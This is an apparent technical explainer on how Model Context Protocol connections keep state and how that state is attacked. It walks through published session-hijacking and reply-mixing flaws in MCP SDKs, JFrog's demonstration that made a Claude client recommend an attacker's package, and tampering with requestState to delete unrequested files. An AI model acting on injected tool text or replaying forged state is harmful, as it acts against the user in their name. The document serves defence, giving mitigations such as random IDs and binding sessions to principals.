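# Session state and context manipulation in connections between AI agents and tools

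## How agents connect to tools and where state is kept

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools and act on the results. A tool can do nearly anything software can, such as search a mailbox, read a file, or add a row to a database. To work over many steps, an agent needs state, which is information that some part of the system keeps from one step to the next and that affects what happens later. Examples include the contents of a shopping basket, the earlier messages of a chat, a saved note about the user's preferences, and the permission to send mail from the user's account. An attacker who takes over or alters one of these can steer the agent, or act in the user's name, without changing the model.

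The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. A developer who writes one MCP server for a calendar, for example, can offer it to every application that supports the standard. The project's main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to its release announcement of 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

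An MCP connection involves a host, a client and a server. The host is the application that runs the model and that the user sees, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. A server is a program that offers tools, and it may run remotely or on the user's own computer. The host contains a separate client for each server, and each client talks only to its own server. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) overview's example, Visual Studio Code creates one client when a user connects it to the server of Sentry, an error-tracking service, and a second client when the user adds a server for local files.

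Under the design principles of the Model Context Protocol, the full conversation stays with the host, and no server can see into another. However, the host puts the replies of all its servers into the same text for the model to read, so the servers are not separated in the model's input.

### One tool call, step by step

That text, called the context, is everything the model receives when it produces its next output. It holds the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's messages, the model's earlier output and the results of earlier tool calls. Suppose a user asks for the weather in San Francisco, and the host is connected to a weather server.

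1. Before the user asks anything, the client sends the server a `tools/list` request. For each tool the server returns a name (here `weather_current`), a description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a formal statement of the inputs it takes. The host merges the lists from all its servers into one.
2. The host sends the model the tool descriptions together with the user's question.
3. The model produces a tool call, a structured piece of text with the tool's name and its arguments: the location "San Francisco" and the units "imperial". "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it.
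4. The host picks out the call, finds the server that offers the tool, and has that server's client send a `tools/call` request. If the host asks for the user's approval, it does so before sending.
5. The server runs its code and returns a result, often plain text.
6. The host adds the tool call and the result to the conversation and sends the whole of it to the model again. The model either answers the user or calls another tool, and the loop goes back to step 3.

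Text from the server enters the context twice, first as the tool's description and later as its result. The description can affect the model even if it never calls the tool. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that OpenAI inserts tool definitions into the system message, where developers put their own instructions.

### Why a model without memory seems to remember

A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next. It can refer back to the user's first question because the host sends that question again every time. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the company's programming interface works this way by default, with the application sending the full conversation history in each request. That history includes the model's earlier answers, but developers may supply answers they wrote by hand rather than genuine ones, and the model has no separate record to check them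 against.

If an agent makes ten tool calls one after another to answer a question, the host sends eleven requests to the model, and ten of them include the result of the first call. A hostile sentence in that result therefore has ten chances to affect what the model does.

Providers can also store the conversation. OpenAI lets a developer create a conversation object with a lasting identifier, or link a new request to the previous response. It saves individual responses for 30 days by default, while items in a conversation object have no such limit. This storage saves the developer some bookkeeping but doesn't give the model a memory, so all the earlier text still counts as billed input on each turn. Anthropic has a similar feature in beta, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use.

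According to He (2026), in *Context engineering*, tool results, the model's reasoning and the user's messages accumulate in the context until the conversation hits the model's length limit or the developer is paying for text that no longer helps. One remedy is compaction, which replaces older context with a summary. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, has the model summarise the message history, then continues from the summary and the five files it accessed most recently. Another remedy is for the agent to write notes to a file and load them again later. Claude Code also reads files named `CLAUDE.md` into the context at the start. With both compaction and notes, a claim that entered through a tool result can stay in use after the result itself is no longer in the context.

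### Two ways of carrying messages

Clients and servers exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a common text format in which each reply includes the identifier of its request. MCP has two standard transports, or ways of carrying these messages.

The simpler transport is stdio, short for standard input and output. The client starts the server as a separate process on the user's machine, writes messages to the process's input, one per line, and reads the replies from its output. Such a server typically has a single client. When the client has finished, it closes the input, waits for the process to exit, and kills it if necessary.

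Streamable HTTP uses the web's ordinary protocol and suits servers that run elsewhere. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) records that it replaced an earlier HTTP transport in version 2025-03-26. The server is an independent process with one web address, and it typically serves many clients. The client sends each message as an HTTP POST. The server can reply with one complete answer, or it can keep the response open and stream several messages, such as progress reports followed by the result.

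A server on the user's own machine can also use HTTP, but unlike with stdio, a hostile web page open in the user's browser could then reach the server by changing the address that the page's domain name points to (DNS rebinding). Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025) therefore requires servers to check the Origin header of each request, and recommends that local servers accept connections only from the same machine.

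For state, the main difference between stdio and HTTP servers is how many clients they serve. A stdio server has one client, connected over one channel. An HTTP server receives a mix of requests from many clients, so if it keeps any state between requests, it needs a way to tell which client that state belongs to.

### The connection up to version 2025-11-25

Up to the MCP version dated 2025-11-25, every connection began with a three-message handshake, described in Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2025). The client sent an `initialize` request with the protocol version it wanted to use, its name, and its capabilities, the optional features it supported, such as passing a server's question to the user. The server replied with the same information about itself and could add free-text instructions. The client then sent an `initialized` notification, and ordinary work could start. If the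 two sides had no version in common, the client was supposed to disconnect.

From then on both sides had to keep to what they had agreed, so both had to store it. Over stdio this was easy, because the server process lasted as long as the connection. An HTTP server could include a session ID in its reply to `initialize`, in a header (a labelled line before the message body) named `MCP-Session-Id`. If it did, the client had to send the ID with every later request. The specification advised servers to make IDs unique and hard to guess, since a server that checks only the ID gives anyone who presents it access to the session.

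Vaswani (2026) points out in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* that the protocol required the handshake but let each developer decide whether to assign an ID and keep state for each client. Vaswani's early server generated a random ID for each new client, kept a table in memory that matched IDs to connections, and looked up the right connection whenever a request came in. A second copy of the server would not have had that table, so operators who ran several copies of such a server usually had to send each client back to the same copy every time or give all the copies a shared store.

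A server could end a session at any time. After that, it had to answer any request that used the old ID with a "not found" error, and the client had to start over with a new handshake. A client that no longer needed a session was supposed to ask the server to delete it, but the server could refuse, so a session could stay open after the user was done with it.

The client could also open a standing stream with an HTTP GET request. The server could use this stream to send the client notifications and requests when no tool call was in progress. If the connection broke, the client could reconnect and name the last event it had received, and the server could replay what came after. A server that offered replay also had to store messages for each client.

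Version 2026-07-28 of the Model Context Protocol removed the handshake, protocol sessions and the GET stream, mainly so that any copy of a server can answer any request. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities. If a server needs to keep state between calls, it returns an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument.

### Five places where state is kept

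| Place | Who writes it | Who reads it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol session (up to version 2025-11-25) | The server, starting at the handshake | The server, on each request that carries the session ID | When the server ends it, at the client's request or on its own |
| Server-side application data, such as a basket or a database row | The server's code, in response to tool calls | The server's code on later calls, sometimes for other users | When the server deletes it, on a schedule its developer chose |
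| Conversation context | The host, from user messages, model output and tool results | The model, on every request | When the host drops or summarises it, or the conversation ends; a provider's copy may last longer |
| Saved memory and files | The agent through its tools, the user, or anyone else with access to the files | The host or the agent, often in later conversations | When someone deletes or overwrites it |
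| Credentials and approvals | A login service issues credentials; the user gives approvals, which the host records | Servers check credentials; the host checks approvals | When they expire or someone withdraws them |

Protocol sessions are still in use. Vaswani describes how a developer can keep an old-style server running for older clients alongside a new one.

These kinds of state end at different times. Suppose a user has an agent fill a basket at an online shop, lets it save a note about clothing sizes, approves its access to the shop account and then closes the chat. The basket is still on the shop's server, the note will be in the context of some later conversation, and the access lasts until it expires or the user withdraws it, even though the matter looks finished to the user.

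State kept in one place can also depend on state kept in another. The Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the new version's release candidate gives the example of a server that creates a basket and returns a `basket_id`, which the model passes when it adds an item. The server stores the basket but relies on the ID in the model's context to find it. If hostile text in the context leads the model to pass a different ID, the server will open a different basket unless it checks who is making the request.

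### Identity, permission and the possible attackers

Authentication is checking who is making a request. Authorisation is the separate decision about whether that party may do what the request asks. The principal is the authenticated user or program on whose behalf a request is made. When an agent makes the request, the principal is normally the user, even though the model chose the action, possibly after reading text that the user never saw.

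Over HTTP, clients usually prove their identity with a bearer token, a credential that works for whoever holds it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends getting tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets users authorise an application to act for them on a service, within set limits, without giving it their password. The client sends the token with every HTTP request. The MCP authorisation rules warn that attackers may obtain tokens from a client's storage, and require each server to reject tokens meant for another. Now that MCP has no handshake, each request must also pass authentication and authorisation independently, as the proposal to remove the handshake specifies.

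None of this stops prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material the model reads and the model follows them against the user's wishes. The resulting request comes from the right client with a valid token, so it looks like any other request to the server.

One possible attacker is the operator of a malicious server, who writes the tool descriptions and results that go into the context and receives every argument the model sends to those tools. The operator cannot see the rest of the conversation unless they manipulate the model into putting it in an argument. A malicious stdio server is more dangerous because it runs on the user's own machine, usually with the user's access to files. A server can also be harmless when the user installs it and become malicious later, since MCP lets servers change their list of tools at any time.

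The attacker may instead be another user of the same server. The server is not malicious, and the attacker has an ordinary account on it but wants someone else's session, basket or unfinished request. They may not need to fool a model, because it is enough for the server to mix up its clients or accept an ID without checking the principal.

An attacker may have no account and no connection to any server. They can write an email, a web page or a comment on code, and wait for an agent to fetch it through a legitimate tool. The host then adds their text to the context as it would any other tool result. If the agent reads the user's mail, anyone who knows the user's email address is a possible attacker.

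## Stolen, guessed and mixed-up sessions

Session hijacking means using someone else's session ID to enter their protocol session. An attacker can guess an ID or find a copy of one. Even without an attacker, two clients can receive each other's data if the server's code sends replies to the wrong connection. Between October 2025 and July 2026, researchers and maintainers documented flaws of all these kinds in published MCP software. Each flaw has a number in the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE).

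### What a hijacker can do

Model Context Protocol (2025) describes two patterns of session hijacking in its security guidance for version 2025-11-25. In one, which it calls impersonation, the attacker sends the server a request with the victim's session ID. A server that accepts the ID as proof of identity carries out the request as if the victim had made it and returns the result to the attacker. If the server gives access to a mailbox, the attacker may be able to read the victim's mail.

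In the other pattern, the attacker plants text in the victim's client. This requires a server that runs as several copies sharing a queue, where one copy leaves messages for another to deliver.

1. The victim's client connects to copy A and receives a session ID.
2. The attacker, who has obtained the ID, sends copy B a malicious event that carries it.
3. Copy B puts the event in the queue, filed under the session ID.
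4. Copy A checks the queue for messages filed under that ID and picks up the event.
5. Copy A sends it to the victim's client as a delayed or resumed reply.
6. The client acts on it.

The attacker never sees a reply, but doesn't need one to deliver a prompt injection. The text reaches the victim's model through a server that the user chose to connect.

The guidance mentions two variants. In the first, an attacker breaks off a request before the answer arrives. If the server replays missed messages, the victim's client may then receive that answer when it reconnects. In the second, an attacker may be able to change which tools the server offers, so the victim's client can end up with tools that nobody on the victim's side knew were enabled.

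To prevent this, the guidance recommends storing queued data under a key of the form `<user_id>:<session_id>`, with the user ID taken from the caller's token. An event from the attacker is then stored under the attacker's user ID, so copy A doesn't find it when it looks under the victim's. The guidance also forbids servers from using sessions for authentication and requires those that implement authorisation to verify every incoming request.

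### Guessing an ID made from a memory address

Oat++ is an open-source C++ web framework, and oatpp-mcp is its MCP component. Researchers at the security company JFrog found that outsiders could predict the component's session IDs (*CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack*, 2025).

The flaw concerns HTTP with Server-Sent Events (SSE), the transport that Streamable HTTP replaced. The client opens a stream with a GET request, and the server answers with a web address that contains the session ID. The client then sends its requests to that address, and the server puts the replies on the open stream. The ID in the address therefore determines which client's stream receives the reply, regardless of who sent the request.

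The session ID in oatpp-mcp was the memory address of the session object, written as a number. Two sessions open at the same time can't have the same address, so the IDs looked unique. But when a session closes, the program frees its memory, and many memory allocators reuse freed addresses. An attacker could open and close many sessions, record their IDs, and wait for the server to give one of them to a real user. According to JFrog, the attacker needed only network access to a server that used the SSE transport.

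The attacker could then send requests with the reused ID, and the server would put the answers on the victim's stream. Most clients accept only a reply whose identifier they expect, but they commonly number their messages by counting upwards, so an attacker can send many requests with low numbers until one matches.

JFrog demonstrated the attack with a Claude client and a test server that returned the names of Python packages. When the user asked for an image-processing package, Claude presented the one the attacker had chosen instead of the real answer. A user who trusted the suggestion would have installed the attacker's software. The attack corrupts what the victim's model reads, but it doesn't by itself show the attacker the victim's data, because the replies go to the victim.

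JFrog recommends that servers create IDs with a cryptographically secure random generator and at least 128 bits of randomness. Clients should also use unpredictable message identifiers and reject any reply that doesn't match an expected identifier and type. JFrog's formal advisory, *JFSA-2025-001494691* (2025), gives no upper limit on the vulnerable versions and no mitigation.

### How hard a random ID is to guess

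Suppose each ID contains b random bits, so that there are 2^b possible IDs, and N sessions are open. A single guess hits one of the open sessions with probability N/2^b. Over q guesses, the chance that at least one succeeds is approximately

p ≈ qN / 2^b

as long as the result is well below 1.

Many servers use a version 4 UUID as the session ID. This standard 128-bit identifier has 6 fixed bits and 122 random ones, which allows about 5.3 × 10^36 possible IDs. An attacker who made a million guesses a second for a year would make about 3.2 × 10^13 guesses. If the server had 10,000 open sessions, the default maximum in the Model Context Protocol's Ruby software kit, the chance of hitting any of them would be about 6 × 10^-20, or one in 17 billion billion. A UUID has six fewer random bits than the 128 JFrog recommends as a minimum, which makes guessing 64 times easier, but at these odds that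 makes no practical difference.

If the session IDs had only 32 random bits, an attacker facing the same 10,000 sessions would need about 430,000 guesses on average, which would take about seven minutes at a thousand guesses a second.

The formula holds only if every ID is equally likely, which was not true of oatpp-mcp because it used memory addresses as session IDs. A memory address can be a 64-bit number, but an attacker with a list of 1,000 recycled addresses needs at most 1,000 tries to guess a victim's ID once the server assigns the victim an address on that list.

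### Replaying a copied ID

A random session ID gives no protection if the attacker already has a copy of it, perhaps from a log file or from watching network traffic. The SSE transport puts the ID in the web address, and web servers commonly log the addresses of requests.

The MCP project publishes official software development kits (SDKs) for several programming languages, and a flaw in one can affect every server built with it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026) describes such a flaw in the Python SDK, CVE-2026-52869. The SDK looked up each request's session by its ID alone, without checking that the caller's credentials matched those used to create the session. An attacker who had a valid token of their own and knew the ID of another user's session could therefore send requests into that session.

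MITRE's *CVE-2026-52869* (2026) classifies this as "Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key". In this class of flaw, the caller supplies the value that selects whose data the program uses, and the program doesn't check whether the caller is entitled to that data.

On the SSE transport, the server delivered its reply to the victim's stream, so the attacker could plant text there but couldn't read the reply. On Streamable HTTP, the server returned the reply to whoever had sent the request, so the attacker could read it. The SSE transport had been vulnerable since the SDK's first release and Streamable HTTP since version 1.8.0.

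The flaw affected only HTTP servers that kept sessions and authenticated their users with the SDK's built-in token check. OSV excludes servers without authentication because they have no separation between clients to bypass. These servers are no safer, because anyone who can reach them can already use them.

### Binding a session to its principal

Version 1.27.2 of the Python SDK fixed the flaw by recording who created each session. The record contains the OAuth client ID, which identifies the application that obtained the token. It also contains the token's issuer (the login service that produced it) and its subject (the user it was produced for), if the server's token-checking code supplies them. On each later request, the SDK compares the caller with this record. If they differ, it returns the same "not found" error as for a session that doesn't exist, so the caller can't tell from the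 reply whether an ID is real.

The subject matters when many people use one application. Suppose Alice and Bob both reach a server through the same hosted assistant, which has registered once with the login service. Their tokens differ, but both carry the assistant's client ID. If the server records only the client ID and the issuer, their records are identical, so Bob can still enter Alice's session if he learns its ID. Recording the subject as well lets the server distinguish the two users and reject Bob's request.

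The upgrade alone may therefore not be enough. OSV advises operators in this position to make sure their token-checking code fills in the subject, for example from the token's `sub` field. Developers who replaced the SDK's authentication with their own have to add an equivalent check.

### Two repairs to the Ruby SDK

The Ruby SDK had a different weakness, CVE-2026-33946, which let an attacker take over a victim's stream. GCVE's *GHSA-QVQR-5CV7-WH35* (2026) traces it to code that stored only one stream for each session ID. When an attacker opened a stream with the victim's session ID, the SDK replaced the victim's stream with the attacker's. From then on, the server sent tool results and notifications to the attacker, and the victim received nothing.

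The report came with two small programs, a victim and an attacker, to run with an example server from the SDK. The victim's program received a notification every three seconds until the attacker's program connected with the same ID. The attacker's program then began to receive the victim's tool results. The advisory calls the disconnection silent, although its test client displayed a message when the stream closed. In a chat application, a user might mistake the disconnection for an ordinary network fault.

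The Python SDK already prevented this takeover by refusing a second stream for a session that had one. However, it could still accept ordinary requests from a stranger, as CVE-2026-52869 later showed. Protecting a session against every kind of request from a stranger requires checking the principal.

In March 2026, according to GCVE, only two of the ten official MCP SDKs, those for C# and Go, tied sessions to users. Most of the others checked only that the session existed. The MCP specification recommended tying sessions to users but didn't require it, and the SDKs' documentation gave developers little guidance on doing it themselves.

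Version 0.9.2 of the Ruby SDK fixed CVE-2026-33946, which was one way of using a stolen session ID, but it still did not bind sessions to their owners. Four months later, OSV's *CVE-2026-67431* (2026) recorded another flaw, present in every version before 0.23.0, that let an attacker with a stolen ID make tool calls in the victim's session. The result went to the victim's stream, and the victim would take it for a legitimate reply, according to Mondoo's *GHSA-5p9g-j988-pcwv*.

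The Ruby SDK still doesn't bind every session to its owner. According to its Model Context Protocol documentation, it does so automatically if the developer turns on its bearer-token authentication. Otherwise the developer has to supply a function that compares the caller with the session's owner. Without either, the SDK checks only that the session exists, that it hasn't expired, and that any Origin header, which browsers send, matches the one recorded at the start. A script can pass the Origin check by leaving the header out.

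By default, the Ruby SDK closes a session after 30 minutes without activity, so an old ID from a log is less useful to an attacker. The timeout doesn't stop someone who uses the ID straight away, and without an ownership check, the attacker's requests count as activity and keep the session open.

A stolen session exposes more or less depending on what the server attaches to it. GCVE notes that failing to bind a session to a user may pose no immediate risk if the session holds nothing sensitive. An attacker in a stolen session can open the victim's files if the tool looks up the user stored when the session began, but only their own if the tool identifies the user from the token on each request.

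### Replies sent to the wrong client

GCVE's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026) attributes CVE-2026-25536, a flaw in the TypeScript SDK, to two ways in which developers reused objects that should have served only one client. The flaw did not require a guessed or stolen session ID.

One of these objects is the transport, which receives requests and sends replies. It kept a table that matched each request's number to the connection waiting for the reply. The SDK's clients all number their requests from 0, so different clients use the same numbers. Suppose Alice's client sends request 3, a search of her mailbox, and Bob's client sends its own request 3 through the same transport object before the search finishes. Bob's entry overwrites Alice's, and the server sends her search results to Bob.

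This can happen without an attack on the server. Bob may be an ordinary user whose model receives Alice's mail and reads it as the result of his own request. An attacker with an account could try to make such collisions more likely by sending many requests while other people are using the server.

The first version of the advisory, reproduced in Docker's *CVE-2026-25536*, states that data could cross between clients "even when authorization was correctly enforced on each individual request." Alice was entitled to search her mailbox, and the server was right to run the search, but it then chose the wrong connection for the answer.

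The other object is the server object, which holds the tools. Some developers created a separate transport for each client but connected them all to a single server object, which kept track of only the most recent one. If Alice sent a request after Bob had connected, the server could send her answer through Bob's transport, and her client would wait until it timed out. Progress reports and questions meant for Alice could also reach Bob if one of his requests had the same number as hers. Otherwise, the SDK raised an error instead of leaking them.

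These mistakes were most common in deployments without sessions. Developers who keep sessions usually create a server object and a transport for each session, which was safe. Without sessions, it is natural to create one server object and one transport when the program starts and send every request through them. If a program created a new transport for each request but shared the server object, only the second problem remained, and tools that returned only a final result were safe, according to GCVE.

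Since version 1.26.0, the SDK raises an error if a developer connects a server object that already has a transport, or uses a sessionless transport for a second request. These mistakes now cause a visible error instead of a hidden leak, but developers still have to change their code. GCVE advises them to create a new server object and a new transport for every request, or for every session if they keep sessions.

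The Ruby SDK had a milder fault of the same kind. *Isolate Stateless Requests in Ephemeral Sessions per SEP-2567* (koic, 2026), which proposed a fix, explains that the SDK's sessionless mode stored each client's description of itself and its capabilities on a server object shared by all clients. Simultaneous requests could therefore read another client's details, and those details stayed on the object after the request ended. The SDK now gives each request its own session object, which exists only while the server handles that request.

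Version 2026-07-28 of MCP removed session IDs, so connections that use it have none for an attacker to steal. But one server program still handles requests from many people and can mix up their data in memory. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* also warns that attackers can steal or guess state handles, the identifiers that servers now return for stored state.

### Demonstrated flaws and real attacks

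Public vulnerability records report no real attack that used any of the four main flaws, but some of these records are old or undated.

| Flaw | Software | What an attacker needed | What it exposed | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-6515 | oatpp-mcp | Network access and a reused ID | The victim's client received replies the attacker had asked for | No fixed version in JFrog's advisory |
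| CVE-2026-52869 | Python SDK | A valid token and a copy of the ID | Requests in the victim's session; on Streamable HTTP, the replies too | 1.27.2 |
| CVE-2026-33946 | Ruby SDK | A copy of the ID | Tool results and notifications meant for the victim | 0.9.2 |
| CVE-2026-25536 | TypeScript SDK | Use of the server at the same time as the victim | Replies meant for another client | 1.26.0 |

The most recent entry, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-52869* (2026), covers the Python flaw. As of 27 November 2026, it listed no evidence of exploitation and no exploit code from Metasploit or Exploit-DB, two widely used public collections. It cited a 0.5% chance that attackers would use the flaw within 30 days, as estimated by a statistical model called the Exploit Prediction Scoring System.

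The evidence on whether oatpp-mcp has been exploited is much older. On 20 October 2025, the day the flaw became public, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) entered "none" under exploitation in the record published by GCVE (2025). That assessment can't cover any later exploitation.

OffSeq's undated entry *CVE-2026-33946* mentions no known exploits in the wild for the Ruby stream takeover, although the two test programs show that the attack works. For the TypeScript SDK, Radical Notion's *lfprojects mcp typescript sdk Vulnerabilities* counts three published flaws, none of them in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. One has a public exploit, but the page's overview doesn't identify which.

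The absence of reports is only weak evidence that nobody has used these flaws. A request with a copied session ID looks much like one from the real client, and a server that didn't check the session's owner may not have logged who sent each request. A mixed-up reply may leave even less trace, because Bob's client receives an answer with a number it expected, while Alice may see only a request that timed out. An accidental leak of this kind also wouldn't appear in a catalogue of attacks.

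## State handles and resumable requests after sessions were removed

Two formal proposals led to the removal of the handshake and sessions in version 2026-07-28. *Make MCP Stateless* (SEP-2575; Hefner and Roth, 2025) proposed dropping the handshake. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (SEP-2567; Alexander, 2026) proposed dropping sessions and the session ID.

Servers still need to keep state, and they can return a handle, such as a `basket_id`, for state they store. If a server has to pause a request, it can give the client a string called `requestState`, which the client sends back to resume the request. Both the handle and the string pass through the client, which an attacker may control.

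### Why the maintainers removed sessions

The old specification didn't define when a session began or ended, so host applications differed. According to Alexander, ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, and Claude.ai did the same until shortly before the proposal. Most desktop applications and code editors opened one session at launch and kept it until the user quit. Web clients typically opened one per page load. Almost no client resumed an earlier session after a restart.

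A server's developer therefore couldn't know what a session would cover. Suppose a server controls a web browser and keeps one browser per session. If the client opens a session for every tool call, the browser is gone before the model can click on anything. If the client opens one session at launch, all the user's conversations share a browser. When one chat opens a page with hostile text, another chat that asks for the current page will read that text, even if nobody has stolen a session ID. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the general hazard of two conversations sharing state through one server, so that instructions from one influence the other.

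A session also limited the model to one of each kind of state, such as one basket and one browser. Alexander gives the example of an agent that sends out several subagents to research products. The subagents need to share a basket but use separate browsers. In a shared session they would interfere with each other's browsing, and in separate sessions each would have its own basket. With explicit identifiers, the main agent creates one basket and gives its ID to all the subagents, and each subagent creates its own browser.

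Another reason for removing sessions was that they led to repeated requests. A server could change its list of tools during a session, so a client had to fetch the list again in every new session, even from servers whose tools never changed. With 20 subagents and 10 servers, that could mean 200 fetches instead of 10. Making sessions optional wouldn't have solved this, because the client can't tell in advance which servers use them.

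The new version lets the tool list differ between users or change over time, but not differ between connections or change as a side effect of another request. An attacker can therefore no longer enable tools in one victim's session. SEP-2575 also removed the replay of missed messages, so an attacker can't interrupt a request and have the victim's client receive the response.

### How many servers used the session ID

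Alexander reports a survey that estimated how many servers the change would break. A language model classified each of 1,000 open-source MCP servers chosen at random.

| What the server did with the session ID | Share | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| No application-level reference to it | 90.0% | None |
| Matched IDs to connections with standard SDK code | 3.5% | An SDK without sessions removes this code |
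| Turned IDs on but never read them | 2.8% | Delete one setting |
| Kept application state under the ID | 2.5% | Use handles or the authenticated principal |
| Routed traffic by it, as a proxy or gateway | 0.7% | A new design |
| Tied authorisation data to it | 0.5% | Use a random value from the server, or the user named in the token |

In a sample of this size, 2.5% is 25 servers and 0.5% is five. The survey suggests that few open-source servers depended on session IDs, but it doesn't show that 90% kept no state. Stdio servers never had session IDs, and Alexander describes stdio servers that keep state in their process as the most common stateful servers. The survey also left out commercial servers with private code, and it counted each server equally regardless of how many users it had.

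Stdio servers that keep state this way still work, but they can mix up conversations because one process may serve every chat since the application started, not just one. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) says not to treat a process as a conversation, and Alexander advises developers of these servers to move to handles.

### Creating a basket and passing its handle

Alexander's main example is a shopping basket.

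1. The model calls `create_basket`. The server stores an empty basket and returns a `basket_id` with the value `bsk_a1b2c3`.
2. The host adds this result to the context, so the model can read the ID.
3. The model calls `add_item` with the ID and the product, a pair of shoes.
4. The server finds the basket, adds the shoes and confirms.
5. The model calls `checkout` with the same ID.

MCP has no special field for handles, so the `basket_id` appears as ordinary text, first in a result and later in an argument. Many servers worked this way before the change. GitHub's server, for example, returns a number for each new pull request (a proposed change to code), and other tools take that number as an argument.

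Because the handle is in the conversation, any client that saves its chats also saves the handle. The user can reopen the chat later on another device and continue with the same basket. The Model Context Protocol maintainers found that this worked better than hidden session state, since the handle is visible to the model, which can pass it from one tool to another. However, the model has to copy the handle correctly, and if the host summarises the conversation, the summary can leave the handle out.

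Alexander recommends handles that reveal nothing about their contents. A model or an attacker could use a handle such as `cart_user42_2026-03-11` to guess others. The description of the tool that creates the basket should also state how long baskets last, because the model can read that description.

### Handle hijacking

Copies of a handle can end up in chat logs, pasted text and the instructions one agent gives another. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance calls the resulting attack state handle hijacking. For example, Alice might paste part of a chat, including her `basket_id`, into a support ticket that Bob can read.

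1. Bob logs in to the same shop with his own account and receives a valid token.
2. He calls `checkout` with his token and Alice's `basket_id`.
3. The server checks the token and finds it valid.
4. The server looks up the basket by its ID alone and finds Alice's.
5. It carries out the call on her basket and returns the result to Bob.

The server checked who Bob was but not whether the basket was his. As with queued session data, the remedy is for the server to store each basket under the handle combined with the user ID from the verified token. The server then finds no basket for Bob's request. The user ID must not be a tool argument, or Bob could enter Alice's.

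The guidance forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication. It recommends tying handles to users but doesn't require it. Strictly tying them would prevent a user from passing a handle to a colleague, which Alexander counts as an advantage of handles. A server that allows sharing needs a list of who may use each basket. Google Docs works this way, so knowing a private document's address isn't enough to open it.

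*New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready* (Pik, 2026) describes the reverse attack, in which a hostile tool result causes the victim's model to use an ID that the attacker chose. The ownership check stops the call if the basket isn't Alice's.

The check doesn't help if Alice has two baskets and hostile text leads her agent to check out the wrong one. Both are hers, so the server accepts the request. The client attached session IDs and the model couldn't change them, but handles let text in the context affect which of the user's own baskets, files or browsers the agent acts on.

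### Servers without authentication

A server that doesn't authenticate its users can't check who is presenting a handle, so anyone who has the handle can get the state behind it. This makes the handle a bearer token, like a password-reset link. Alexander advises developers of such servers to generate handles with at least 128 random bits and to limit how long they last. The short ID in the basket example would be too easy to guess, since six hexadecimal characters allow only about 17 million values.

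Randomness doesn't protect a handle that someone has copied. Hostile text could make the model send the handle to an attacker. The server can't distinguish the attacker from the user, so its main protection is the time limit. Alexander's sample wording for a basket tool has baskets expire after 24 hours without use, but an attacker could keep a basket from expiring by using it once a day, which a fixed end date would prevent.

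It is unclear how many servers are in this position. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) cites a scan by the security company Censys that found 12,520 MCP services reachable from the public internet in late April 2026. That figure doesn't show how many lacked authentication or used handles.

### Pausing a request to ask the user

A tool sometimes needs an answer in the middle of a call, such as permission to delete something. Up to version 2025-11-25, the server could ask while the original request stayed open. This was hard to do when several copies of a server were running, because the answer had to reach the copy that was waiting for it.

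The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* describes the replacement. The server ends the first request early, and the client resends it with the answer. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) uses the example of a tool that deletes files.

1. The client sends a `tools/call` request to delete three files, a, b and c.
2. The server returns a result of type `input_required`. It contains the question "Delete 3 files?" and a `requestState` string that records the operation, the files and the step reached.
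3. The first request is now over, and the server can forget it.
4. The client asks the user, who agrees.
5. The client sends the call again under a new request number. It includes the original arguments, the user's answer and the unchanged `requestState`.
6. Any copy of the server can read the state, delete the files and return a result of type `complete`.

Supabase, a database company, had wanted to ask users such questions but couldn't easily do so because its MCP server kept no sessions. Supabase's head of product, quoted in the Model Context Protocol's release announcement, gives the examples of asking users to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data.

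The server can put the state itself in the string, as in the deletion example, or store the state and put only a reference in the string. With a reference, every copy of the server needs access to the same storage. Körbächer suggests putting the state in the string for small, short-lived tasks, and using a reference when the state is large or too sensitive to leave the server.

### Altering requestState

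The client must return `requestState` exactly as it received it and must not read it. But an attacker can write a client that ignores these rules, or take over one that follows them.

In Körbächer's example, the server encodes the state in base64, a text format that anyone can decode. The attacker changes step 1 to step 2 and replaces the three files with `/etc/passwd`, which lists the user accounts on a Unix system. The server resumes at step 2 as if the user had already agreed, and deletes a file that was not in the original request.

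Prompt injection alone is less likely to achieve this, because a well-designed client keeps `requestState` away from the model, unlike a handle, which the model has to see. However, Körbächer warns that general-purpose client code may copy the string into the conversation or logs, where others could read it.

Even if the server detects every change to `requestState`, that doesn't prove the user agreed. The answer also comes from the client, and a malicious client can answer yes without showing anyone the question. Protecting `requestState` preserves the server's own earlier decisions, such as that files a, b and c are in a folder the user may change. A server that needs proof of consent has to get it another way, such as on a web page where the user logs in.

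### Adding a message authentication code

MCP requires servers to protect `requestState` with a message authentication code (MAC) or a similar method if the state affects authorisation, access to resources or the application's logic. A MAC is a short code computed from the data and a secret key, so someone who changes the data without knowing the key can't produce the matching code. Servers may omit this protection only if tampering can cause nothing worse than a failed request.

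The specification also recommends recording whom the state belongs to, when it expires and which request it came from. A protected version can use four fields:

- P, the authenticated principal
- D, a digest of the request, which is a fixed-length fingerprint of the method, tool name and arguments
- E, the expiry time
- S, the state itself

With a secret key K, the server computes

T = HMAC(K, P ‖ D ‖ E ‖ S)

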